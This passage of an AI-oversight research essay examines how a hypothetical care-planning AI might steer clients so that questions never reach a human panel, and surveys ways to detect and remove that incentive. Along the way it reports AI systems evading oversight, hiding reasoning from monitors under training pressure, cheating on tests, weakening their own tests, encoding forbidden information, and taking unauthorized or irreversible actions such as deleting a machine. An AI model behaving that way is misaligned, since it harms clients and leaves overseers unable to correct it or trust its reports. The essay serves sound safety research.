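Favoring reversible changes can count against changes that almost everyone wants. Smallpox eradication was meant to be permanent, and few people would want the disease brought back so that later generations could decide for themselves. A strict rule in favor of reversible changes would also lead the planner to prefer gentle daily persuasion, which it can stop at any time, to removing a staircase that a client keeps falling down, even if she has asked for it to be removed.

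Openness to others can conflict with what the person concerned wants. The woman who refuses night visits may welcome a private exemption the day before the panel meets, and she has no duty to spend an afternoon describing her falls to strangers for the sake of later clients. The planner could protect those clients by sending the panel the question without her name, but it would do so only if its goal included getting the question answered.

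Sometimes applying a test would do harm. To ask the widow with dementia whether she would endorse her carers' pretense if she knew the motive, someone would have to tell her that her husband is dead. Nobody can ask people who do not exist yet, such as the willing slaves whom Armstrong's default rule would keep anyone from creating.

How much weight to give each test is therefore also a value question, which the planner's objective does not settle. A planner that could choose the test for its own plans would rarely fail. For the three packages, it could point out that it had not influenced anyone's answers and that the clients said they were happy.

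## Detecting steering from outside and inside

The panel can easily count the questions it receives, but it can't tell from a fall in that count whether the care planner is steering. Suppose 10% of the planner's cases are unusual, and it asks the panel about half of them. Its *query rate*, the share of all cases in which it asks for a ruling, is then 5%. A year later the rate is 1%. The planner may have learned from past rulings and now ask about only one unusual case in ten. Or it may still ask about half of them, but only 2% of its cases are now unusual. With 10,000 cases a year, the panel gets 100 questions either way.

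### Splitting the fall in two

Demographers have a standard method for this kind of problem. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to split the difference between two such rates into a part due to the towns' age structures and a part due to their death rates at each age, as *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) explains. An auditor can split a change in the query rate the same way, into a part due to changes in the mix of cases and a part due to changes in the query rate for each kind of case.

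Let *w* be the share of all cases that are of a given kind, and *a* the share of those cases in which the planner asks. The query rate is the sum of *w* × *a* over all kinds. If 0 marks the first year and 1 the second, the change in the rate is the sum of two effects:

mix effect = Σ (*w*₁ − *w*₀) × (*a*₀ + *a*₁)/2

asking effect = Σ (*a*₁ − *a*₀) × (*w*₀ + *w*₁)/2

The mix effect comes from a change in the *case mix*, the proportions of different kinds of case that reach the system. The asking effect comes from asking more or less often about the same kinds of case. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of the job market, includes this version of the formula. In the care example, the planner never asks about ordinary cases, so only the unusual ones contribute.

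| | Unusual cases | Share asked about | Query rate | Asking effect (points) | Mix effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 50% | 5% | | |
| Planner asks less | 10% | 10% | 1% | −4 | 0 |
| Fewer unusual cases | 2% | 50% | 1% | 0 | −4 |
| Some of each | 4% | 25% | 1% | −1.75 | −2.25 |

When the mix and the asking rate both change, their effects overlap, and the formula divides the overlap equally. Measuring the mix effect at the first year's asking rate would give 3 points instead of 2.25, and measuring it at the second year's rate would give 1.5. No method is more correct than the others, so auditors should choose one before they see the figures.

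A planner may ask less because it has learned what people want or because it has started to guess, so a large asking effect does not prove learning. An auditor can check by sending the panel some of the unusual cases that the planner decided alone. If the panel disagrees with 3 decisions out of 100, the planner has probably learned what people want, but if the panel disagrees with 40, the planner is guessing.

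The result also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the cases. Suppose the 1,000 unusual cases in the first year consist of 500 clients who want gas stoves, about whom the planner always asks, and 500 who want odd mealtimes, about whom it never does. The planner then has the gas cut off in most buildings, and 400 of the clients who wanted gas request a special electric stove instead, which is unusual but needs no ruling. The planner now asks about 10% of the 1,000 unusual cases, down from 50%. An auditor with a single category for unusual cases would attribute the whole fall to asking less, while one with a separate category for gas stoves would attribute it to a mix effect. More elaborate statistics do not necessarily help, since *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that popular extensions of Kitagawa's method can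 assign a difference to the wrong source.

The planner's own records are a poor basis for the categories. If it offers only three packages, the man who wanted gas will appear in its records as an ordinary client with an electric stove. Someone other than the planner has to ask a sample of clients what they want before they see the packages.

### Finding out who changed the mix

A mix effect does not show that the planner caused the change. Gas may have become expensive, or a new generation of clients may never have cooked with it.

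The usual solution is to compare places that have the system with places that don't yet. Suppose a northern region adopts the planner, and its share of unusual cases falls from 10% to 2%. Over the same period, the share falls from 10% to 7% in a southern region that hasn't adopted it yet. If the north would otherwise have followed the south's trend, the planner caused 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points of the north's fall. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. The assumption about trends is easier to defend when many regions adopt the planner in an order decided by lottery.

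Companies may already have suitable data from phased rollouts. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (2023) notes that companies use these rollouts mainly for engineering reliability, but that the variation they create over time can also help researchers estimate effects.

The comparison can be distorted if the waiting regions prepare for the system. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) recommends comparing with places that never adopt a policy when places due to adopt it later may change their behavior in advance. If the south replaces its gas stoves early to be ready for the planner, part of the planner's effect will look like an outside trend.

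A second difficulty is *interference*, the statistical term for situations where one person's outcome depends on the treatment that others receive (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020, *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*). Suppose an auditor assigns half the clients in an apartment building to the planner and half to a human coordinator, and the planner has the building's gas supply cut off. Both groups lose the use of their stoves, so the auditor finds no difference between them, even though the planner caused the whole change.

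Assigning entire regions avoids this mistake. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (Viviano and Rudder, 2020) develops experiments for large groups whose members affect each other in unknown ways. But effects can cross regional borders, for instance if a national supplier stops making gas stoves because people in so many regions no longer want them. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) separates the effect of a place's own adoption from the effect of adoption elsewhere, and applies the method to the spread of community health centers. The method relies on places that never adopt.

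An auditor would most like to know how the case mix would differ if everyone had the planner rather than no one. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) estimates this kind of total effect by fitting a curve to the average outcome at each stage of a rollout. The estimate can depend heavily on the curve's shape. Suppose unusual cases make up 10% of all cases before the rollout, 9.7% when the planner covers a tenth of the population and 9.3% when it covers a fifth. A straight line through the first and last figures predicts 6.5% at full coverage, while a quadratic curve through all three predicts 2.5%. With ordinary sampling error, an auditor could not tell from figures this close together which prediction to believe.

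### Measuring what a system could do

Unlike a rollout, which measures what the planner has done, performative power measures how far the planner could change people's behavior. It is the maximum effect over all available actions, so the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound. An auditor can therefore estimate it without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds.

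Hardt and colleagues show how to get such a bound from the order in which a platform displays things. Suppose the platform scores every item and shows each user the two highest-scoring ones. A small change to the scoring could swap the order of those two items for all users. Because the platform can make this swap, the swap's average effect on what people choose cannot exceed the platform's performative power.

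Hardt and colleagues apply the method to an earlier study of search advertising, which compared ads that scored just high enough for the first slot with ads that narrowly missed it. Being in the first slot added 0.0048 clicks per display, or 21% of the second slot's average of about 0.023. To extend the result from one user to all users, they have to assume that the ads one person sees do not affect what another person clicks.

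An auditor could run the same kind of test on the care planner by showing the standard package first to a random half of clients and second to the rest. If 62% choose it when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the planner's performative power over the choice is at least 0.12. The true figure could be far higher, because the planner can do more drastic things than reorder a list. The conclusion would be weaker if neighbors compared their lists.

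A large lower bound on performative power, *P*, is a warning, but the display method cannot supply an upper bound, so a small result does not show that *P* is small. An auditor would need an upper bound to rule out a large gain from steering. According to Hardt and colleagues, a firm can gain at most 4 × *L* × *P* by steering, where *L* is how sharply the firm's prediction error responds to changes in the data. They see performative power as a way to flag cases for investigation, and say that a finding of harm needs further argument.

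### When no comparison group is left

The regional comparisons need people whom the planner does not affect. If every region eventually adopts it, researchers have to limit the analysis to periods when at least one region has not yet done so, according to *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022). For example, if the last region adopts the planner in the third year, the comparison can measure stove replacements in the first two years, but not a loss of interest in cooking that takes ten years to develop.

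Some regions may have had the planner before anyone began keeping records. *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) shows that comparing such a region with one that never adopts the planner can reveal only whether the planner's effect has grown or shrunk. If unusual cases stay at 2% in one region and 10% in the other, the estimated change in the effect is zero, but the planner might have caused the entire gap years earlier, or none of it. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how cases in the region with the planner would have changed without it. Nobody can check that assumption because nobody has observed the region without the planner.

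Auditors could switch the planner off in a few regions, but this would not restore the old conditions. The gas pipes would still be gone, and clients would be used to their timetables. The share of unusual cases might barely change in the first year, so a careless auditor could conclude that the planner had never affected it.

An auditor could still experiment with the order of the list, because such experiments compare clients who all have the planner. They would measure how easily the planner can influence people who have already lived with it for years. To know what those people would have wanted without it, the auditor would need records from before the planner arrived, or regions that had stayed out of the rollout and gone without its benefits.

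### Drawing the planner's incentives

Before deploying a system, when there is no behavior to compare, designers can check whether it would have a reason to steer. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) does this with *causal influence diagrams*. Each diagram shows an agent's decision, the score the agent tries to maximize and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

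In a simple diagram of the care planner, the decision is which options to offer a client. The planner must send any ambiguous request to the panel, and each ruling lowers its score. The diagram has these arrows:

- original wishes → options offered
- original wishes → client's request
- options offered → client's request → question for the panel → score
- options offered → risk of fire → score
- options offered → client's pleasure in cooking

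Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its score. They call this incentive an *instrumental control incentive*. The path from the options through the client's request and the panel to the score meets this condition, so the planner may have an incentive to offer fewer options to prevent a question.

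No arrow leads from the planner's decision to the client's original wishes. The planner would score higher if the client had never wanted gas, but it cannot change what he wanted before it made the list. It can still benefit from knowing his wishes, because they help it predict his requests.

Knowing a variable is useful to an agent only if the variable could provide information about the agent's score that its decision and other observations don't already provide. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, an applicant's high school is useful to know because it affects the quality of their education. Gender is not useful to know because it has no effect on grades in the diagram.

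| Variable | Can the decision affect it? | Can it affect the score? | Possible incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wishes | No | Yes | To observe |
| Client's request | Yes | Yes | To control |
| Question for the panel | Yes | Yes | To control |
| Client's pleasure in cooking | Yes | No | None |

Even without an incentive, the planner can destroy the client's pleasure in cooking as a side effect of removing the stove. The analysis does not cover side effects.

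Small changes to the diagram can change the result. If the planner also chats with clients every day, there may be another path from those conversations to the clients' later wishes, and then to the request, the panel and the score. The planner may then have an incentive to change what people want as well as what it offers them. If rulings had no direct effect on the score, the arrow from the question to the score would disappear, along with the incentive to prevent the question. But if the score also depended on the panel's answer, a path through the answer would remain, and the planner might still avoid a ruling it expected to lower its score.

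A missing path in the diagram rules out a control incentive, but an existing path shows only that one is possible, not how strong it is. The two stove-replacement programs compared earlier have the same arrows, but only one of them would be worthwhile if rulings were free.

### What designers have to know first

Drawing the diagram requires knowing what causes what. Everitt and colleagues say that this is easier because some of the causal links are design choices. The planner's designers know, for example, whether they charge rulings to its budget. But they might be wrong about whether a friendly daily chat changes people's wishes, because that depends on the people. If they assumed that the chat only collects information, they would leave out the arrow from the chat to people's wishes and conclude that the planner had no reason to influence anyone. An experiment that randomly varies the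 conversation could show whether that arrow belongs in the diagram.

The arrows into the score are also less certain than they look, because they should reflect what training rewards, which may differ from what the designers intended. In the unit tests by Krueger and colleagues, some agents gave up current reward to improve their own future, although their instructions counted only the current round. A diagram based on those instructions would have shown no incentive to do so.

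Everitt and colleagues' results apply to one decision at a time. A planner that sets the list of options and later chooses whether to ask makes two decisions, so the care diagram treats the later one as a fixed rule. The method also has difficulty with causal relationships that change over time. A client who ignores the planner's opinions in January may rely on them by December, and designers might then need a different diagram for the same client.

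### Reading the model's reasoning

A diagram describes what an ideal optimizer would gain. Auditors can check whether an actual system acts for that reason by looking at how it reaches its decisions. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. If the planner wrote that leaving gas off the list would avoid a hearing, an auditor would have direct evidence of a motive that its actions alone would not reveal. Reading every chain of thought would take people too long, so developers often have another AI model do it.

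The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, studies how well this works. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can use its actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on tests of leading models before their release and finds that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One problem, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is that models can increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

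This trend is especially bad for detecting steering, because steering actions look ordinary. In one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. UK AISI says this set off a security alert. A care planner that shortened a list of packages would not set one off. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Monitoring for steering may have no other clue to rely on.

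Punishing a model for suspicious reasoning can make matters worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model mentioned shortcuts much less by the end, but its solutions showed more signs of them, and it left a larger share of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions stayed roughly constant. Similarly, if a developer penalized the planner for writing about hearings, the planner could keep avoiding them but stop writing about it.

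A planner's reasoning can also look innocent because the planner has no hidden plan. If developers repeatedly kept the version of the planner with the fewest open cases, they could end up with one that prefers short lists and never thinks about the panel. An auditor who read everything it wrote would find no plan to steer, even though the selection process had favored steering.

*Interpretability* research could help with models that write little, because it examines their internal computations. Researchers could train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it predicts that a request will go to the panel. A successful probe would show that the information is present, but not that the planner uses it. To test that, the researchers could suppress the activity while the planner draws up its list. If gas stoves reappeared among the options and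 little else changed, the prediction of a hearing had probably influenced the list. The test would be less conclusive if the same activity also represented a legitimate consideration, such as the danger of fire.

### Offering a way to make the question disappear

Behavioral tests don't require researchers to interpret a model's internals, because they can change one feature of a situation and see whether the model acts differently. No evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a model will remove an ambiguous situation to avoid a ruling, but existing ones cover related behavior. Google's report has separate assessments of harmful manipulation and of cheating and overreach. UK AISI counts attempts to cheat on its tests and treats those counts as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts.

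A direct test could put a model in charge of a simulated care service. The model has to get a ruling before it grants an ambiguous request, but it can also edit the list of options for a small charge. The instructions permit edits for good reasons and mention that some clients value having gas. If they prohibited removing it, the test would mainly measure obedience. The researchers then run several versions that differ only in what the ruling involves. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

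| Version | Runs in which the model removes gas |
|---|---|
| The panel has already allowed gas, so no ruling is needed | 10% |
| Ruling needed, free, answer uncertain | 12% |
| Ruling needed, expensive, answer uncertain | 30% |
| Ruling needed, free, model expects an answer that would lower its score | 25% |

The model removes gas in 10% of runs even when no question is involved, perhaps to prevent fires. Making rulings expensive raises the figure from 12% to 30%, which suggests that the model removes gas to save on rulings. The last version raises it from 12% to 25% although asking is free, so the model also seems to remove gas to avoid answers that would lower its score. A test with only the expensive version could not separate these reasons from safety.

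Researchers may need many runs because the behavior could be rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 30% at the 5% significance level, they need about 60 runs of each version. For rates of 1% and 3%, they need nearly 800 of each. A rate of 3% would still be important in a system that writes 10,000 plans a year.

Such a test would have to disguise its purpose. A model could easily recognize a setup that places an editing tool next to an expensive hearing, and it might then behave better than it would in real use. Researchers could hide the choice among dozens of routine tasks, or use records from a real service with the names removed. They would also need longer simulations to detect slower methods. A model might leave the list alone in every short test but use a year of evening conversations to persuade the woman who refused night visits to accept them.

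## Designs that remove the incentive

Tests like these can reveal a planner that steers, but it would be better to remove its incentive to steer. To do that, designers can change how they score the planner or let someone else choose which cases get a ruling. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these designs against steering itself. The evidence comes from related problems, mostly on small grids and in simulations.

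### Giving no credit for a changed case mix

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, because rewarding an agent for influencing them well would require someone to decide what people ought to believe. A *path-specific objective* avoids that decision by giving the agent no credit for reward it gains through the delicate part.

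To calculate it, designers choose a default action *ā* and estimate the value *Z*(*ā*) that the delicate variable would have under that action. They then score every action *a* as if the variable had that value:

Score(*a*) = *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))

In the home-care example, *Z* could be the case mix, and the default could be to leave the list of care packages unchanged. With the earlier figures for 10,000 plans, a new list costs 500 and cuts the yearly cost of rulings from 1,000 to 200.

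| | Price of list | Rulings, ordinary score | Ordinary total | Rulings, path-specific score | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old list | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Adopt the new list | −500 | −200 | −700 | −1,000 | −1,500 |

The new list is 300 better on the ordinary score and 500 worse on the path-specific one. The same would be true if the planner reduced the cases by replacing stoves or persuading clients at the same cost. The path-specific score still counts a change's other benefits, so replacing stoves would still improve it if fire safety alone made the replacement worthwhile.

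The result depends on which variable the designers protect. If they protect only clients' wishes, the planner can still gain from a short list, because that leaves those wishes unchanged. If they protect the number of rulings, an extra question no longer lowers the planner's score, so it may ask about everything. If they protect the case mix, the planner can gain by learning from past rulings and asking less about the same kinds of case. But someone has to define the kinds, and the planner can steer within a category that is too broad, such as one that groups gas stoves with odd mealtimes. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

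The default is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, designers cannot measure these effects with experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They could simulate what a trusted human coordinator would have done, apply a rule for how the case mix usually changes, or assume the case mix stays as it is now. A poor estimate still removes the incentive, as long as it does not depend on the planner's actions.

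Removing the incentive to cause a change does not create one to prevent it. In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 and the long way is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path goes the long way, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, a planner with a path-specific score would not remove gas to avoid hearings, but it might remove gas to prevent fires, and the hearings would still disappear.

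Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate. Over 100 runs, the path-specific score slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained, but the simulation has drift built in, so interests drifted even when a recommender chose articles at random. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

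### Looking only a short way ahead

Another remedy is to train the planner to count only rewards that arrive soon. With 10,000 plans, the new list saves 800 a year and breaks even after seven and a half months. A planner that counted only rewards from the next six months would not adopt it. With 50,000 plans, the list would break even in under seven weeks, and the same planner would adopt it.

A short horizon works best against slow methods, such as a year of friendly persuasion, but it does not prevent steering that brings an immediate reward. If the planner leaves gas off one man's list while writing his plan, it avoids his hearing in the same step. Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon can hide the later harms of influence. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which raises engagement at first but later erodes trust.

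A planner that ignores the future would also plan badly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having an overseer supply the foresight. The method trains the system one step at a time, and the reward for each step includes the overseer's judgment of how useful that step will be later.

The researchers tested the one-step method on a language model that solved programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote tests, then wrote a program that earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its scores were high but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With the one-step method, its scores were lower and its programs were better. The comparison used ten training runs for each method and the same rewards for both. The result is relevant to steering because the model trained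 the ordinary way made its own later task easier, although it did so by weakening a test rather than by avoiding a human decision.

The overseer has to judge a step before seeing its results. In another task, a model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. When the researchers approved summaries based on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. A care panel would make the same mistake if it approved lists according to how few hearings followed.

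The method leaves the system with a reason to mislead the overseer about a step. It also rules out good plans that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder. The researchers did not recommend their method for the systems of early 2025, because the risks it addresses were still limited.

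Selection can also bring back the incentive that a short horizon removes, as population-based training did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. This selection can happen outside training. Suppose a city buys care planning from several companies and each year renews only the cheapest contract. Every planner may look only one step ahead, but the city will tend to keep the one whose clients have stopped raising hard questions, because those clients cost less to serve.

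### Penalties for lost options

Designers can also penalize the planner for what it destroys. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty *β* × *d* from the reward, where

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*n*) × Σ*ₓ* max{*R*(*s*′, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0}

Here *s* is the present state, *s*′ is the baseline state and *n* is the number of possible states *x*. *R*(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states.

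Suppose a home can have gas or electric cooking, and night visits or none, giving four possible states. The planner can reach all four at the baseline, but only the two with electric cooking after it permanently removes the gas pipes, so *d* is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If removing the pipes saves 2 on a ruling, the penalty *βd* exceeds that saving when *β* is above 4.

A related method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalizes an agent for gains as well as losses in its ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the *future-tasks method*, which rewards an agent for remaining able to do other things later. In one puzzle, an agent collecting three coins can trap boxes against the walls. Without the extra reward, it caused three such side effects per episode. An approximate version of the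 method reduced this to about one, but the exact version ran out of memory.

Such penalties work best against changes that nobody can undo. A serious weakness is that *R* measures what the agent can reach rather than what the client can. If the planner could have the gas reconnected in a day, the penalty for disconnecting it would be very small, even though the man who wants to cook cannot order the work. Designers could measure clients' options instead, but they would need a model of what each client can do.

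Language models sometimes close off options when there is no penalty for doing so. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a box-pushing puzzle without explaining the goal or the safety rules. The models scored 6 to 10 points lower on a hidden safety measure than on the visible reward, each of which had a maximum of about 45. The gap is modest, and confusion about the task may explain part of it.

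*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score each possible action, and the penalty adds up how far those scores differ from those of a cautious default. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, so the rate of harm settles near a chosen target. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, this substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. But the adjustment relies on someone recording the harm. If a short list of packages produces a year without complaints, the weight falls and the planner becomes freer to shorten the list again.

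### Keeping the world still

An agent that loses reward when options disappear has a reason to stop other people from using them up. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries dishes to a hungry customer. Eating a dish is irreversible, so an agent whose baseline is the starting state takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. They call this *interference*. In the 2020 experiments, a future-tasks agent with no baseline policy interfered in every episode. It stopped interfering when the baseline was an agent that did nothing. In the approximate version, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

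A planner can steer away from a value question by interfering with someone's choice. Suppose the widow with dementia wants to give her husband's piano to a grandson. The gift would be hard to reverse, and the planner's objective does not settle whether she may make it. A planner penalized for lost options could talk her out of it, which would keep every option open but prevent the case from reaching the panel.

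Comparing the planner with a world where it does nothing solves this, because she would have given the piano away anyway. But it misses options that lapse. If nobody renews the gas contract, the home has no gas in the do-nothing world either, so the planner receives no penalty. A comparison with the starting state would catch the lapse, but it would also penalize the planner for the piano. A better baseline might be a conscientious human coordinator, who would renew the contract and help to move the piano, but designers would have to specify in advance what the coordinator would do. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open.

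They also changed their advice on when the comparison should begin. If an agent's actions are compared with doing nothing from the start, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. In 2018 they avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. In 2020 they pointed out a flaw in that approach and recommended comparing from the start. An agent that leaves a house with the door open is penalized for the vase that the wind will break, but the penalty stays the same if it then closes the door, so it has no reason to go back. For a planner that has run for years, a comparison that begins today has a similar flaw, because a building without gas pipes would count as normal.

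### Rulings on cases the planner does not choose

The designs so far still let the planner influence which questions reach the panel. An outside body could instead interview a random sample of clients before they saw any list. The panel would rule on the cases the interviewers found, and the interviewers could add invented ones. The planner would pay a fixed annual charge for rulings, so removing a stove would not save it money.

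Nobody appears to have tried such a design against steering. The closest proposal is *decoupled approval*, from 2020, which Farquhar and colleagues discuss. People give feedback on an action other than the one the agent took, so the agent gains less by tampering with the feedback on its own action.

Sampled rulings would also weaken the incentive to avoid an unwelcome answer, because the panel might give that answer anyway. They would make steering easier to detect, too. Once the panel has ruled that forgetful clients may keep gas stoves under certain conditions, anyone can check whether clients who meet those conditions still have them.

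A sample can miss rare questions. If the outside body interviews 200 of 10,000 clients, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of 50 clients who share a problem, but only a 2% chance of finding a particular client whose problem is unique. If the planner paid separately for rulings outside the sample, it could still profit by avoiding the unique cases. The sample also becomes less useful as the planner shapes more lives, because clients may no longer want what the planner has taught them to do without. The panel would then have to rely on invented cases.

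There are good reasons to distrust rulings on invented cases. Hart's objection to settling issues "in the dark" applies, since the panel would rule on gas stoves without meeting anyone who wants one. Whoever writes a case also chooses its details, so the planner must not write it. Invented cases also can't cover developments that nobody foresees. For example, nobody in 1940 could have written a useful case about a ventilator.

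US federal courts decline to answer hypothetical questions, but Canada's Supreme Court accepts them from the federal government. In 1998 it ruled on whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, although Quebec had not tried to. People had debated that question for decades, unlike most questions an AI system might raise.

A panel could measure its reliability by ruling on a real case and then, some months later, on the same case with the names changed and presented as invented. If its answers differ in 30 of 100 such pairs, but in only 5 of 100 when it hears a real case twice, invented cases are a poor substitute for real ones. In the example of the man's stove, if at least four in ten rulings are wrong, asking the panel is no better than keeping the stove without asking.

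A less reliable ruling could still serve temporarily, since it would only have to keep an option open. For example, the panel might decide from an invented case that gas should stay available until a real client asks for it, and then hear that client in full.

### Cheaper rulings and credit for questions

A simpler approach is to reduce the planner's cost for each ruling. With 10,000 plans, the new list avoids 400 rulings and costs 500, so it isn't worthwhile if a ruling costs less than 1.25. The panel could save staff time by ruling on whole classes of case, but it might then overlook what is special about one person. The designers could also charge the rulings to someone else's budget, which would change the planner's incentive without saving any staff time.

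Designers could instead give the planner credit for each question it raises. Some current models need encouragement to stop and check. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models took unauthorized actions in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks and 8.4% of the others. The overall rate varied by a factor of 4.7 among models that completed their tasks about equally often, which suggests that a model can be more careful without being less useful. The benchmark measures only unauthorized actions, so it would not detect a model that prevented an ambiguous request from being made.

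If the credit is too large, the planner will ask many needless questions. Suppose a ruling lowers the planner's score by 2 and each question raises it by 3. The planner then gains 1 by asking whether a client may have tea. It could also gain by creating ambiguity, for instance by offering clients strange choices that need a hearing.

A credit smaller than the charge avoids this. With 10,000 plans, a credit above 0.75 makes the new list a loss, and a credit below 2 keeps needless questions unprofitable. With 50,000 plans, the list avoids 2,000 rulings for the same 500, so the credit has to be above 1.75 and still below 2. The range of workable credits narrows as the system grows.

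They could widen that room by rewarding only questions that the panel agrees needed a ruling. If such a question earns 3 points and every ruling deducts 2, the planner asks when it estimates the chance of agreement at above two-thirds. This would reduce the excess questions but leave the more doubtful ones unasked, and it would still reward the planner for creating real ambiguity. The outside body could fix this by supplying the cases itself and giving credit for the share of hard ones that the planner recognized. This would train the planner to notice hard questions but would not reward it for leaving people free to raise them. These reward rules are also untested as remedies for steering.

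Making rulings cheaper to obtain or offering a small credit would not stop a planner that expects an unfavorable answer, as when it settles the case about night visits to avoid a ruling that would be expensive to follow.

### Approval before an option disappears

The planner could also be required to ask before it removes an option from many people at once. Checking irreversible actions already has practical value. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test of AI agents on business software, reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine that nobody could restore. It suggests keeping people involved as one way to limit such damage without taking tools away from the agent. Krakovna and colleagues mention a 2018 method in which an agent may freely change some features of its surroundings but asks its supervisor about changing others.

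For the care planner, the rule might require a hearing before any change that takes an option away from more than 50 clients. One hearing about gas could then protect thousands of kitchens. The planner could evade the rule by changing 49 kitchens at a time, so the limit would have to apply to the running total. When an option lapses, there is no action to approve, so someone would also have to keep a list of existing options and check every year whether they were still available.

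The panel approving a change would need to know what it was for, but the planner's proposal might mention only fire safety. The panel could put the burden of proof on the planner, as US courts do with a defendant who stops a disputed practice. The planner would then have to show that the change would be worthwhile even if getting a ruling took no time or effort. The panel would also have to hear from clients who would lose something, and someone other than the planner would have to choose them.

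The panel could approve electric stoves for most buildings and keep gas in a few, where clients could move if they wished. This would cost more than a uniform system, and some people would not want to move. But some clients would still cook with gas and could bring a case, and auditors could still compare the gas buildings with the rest.
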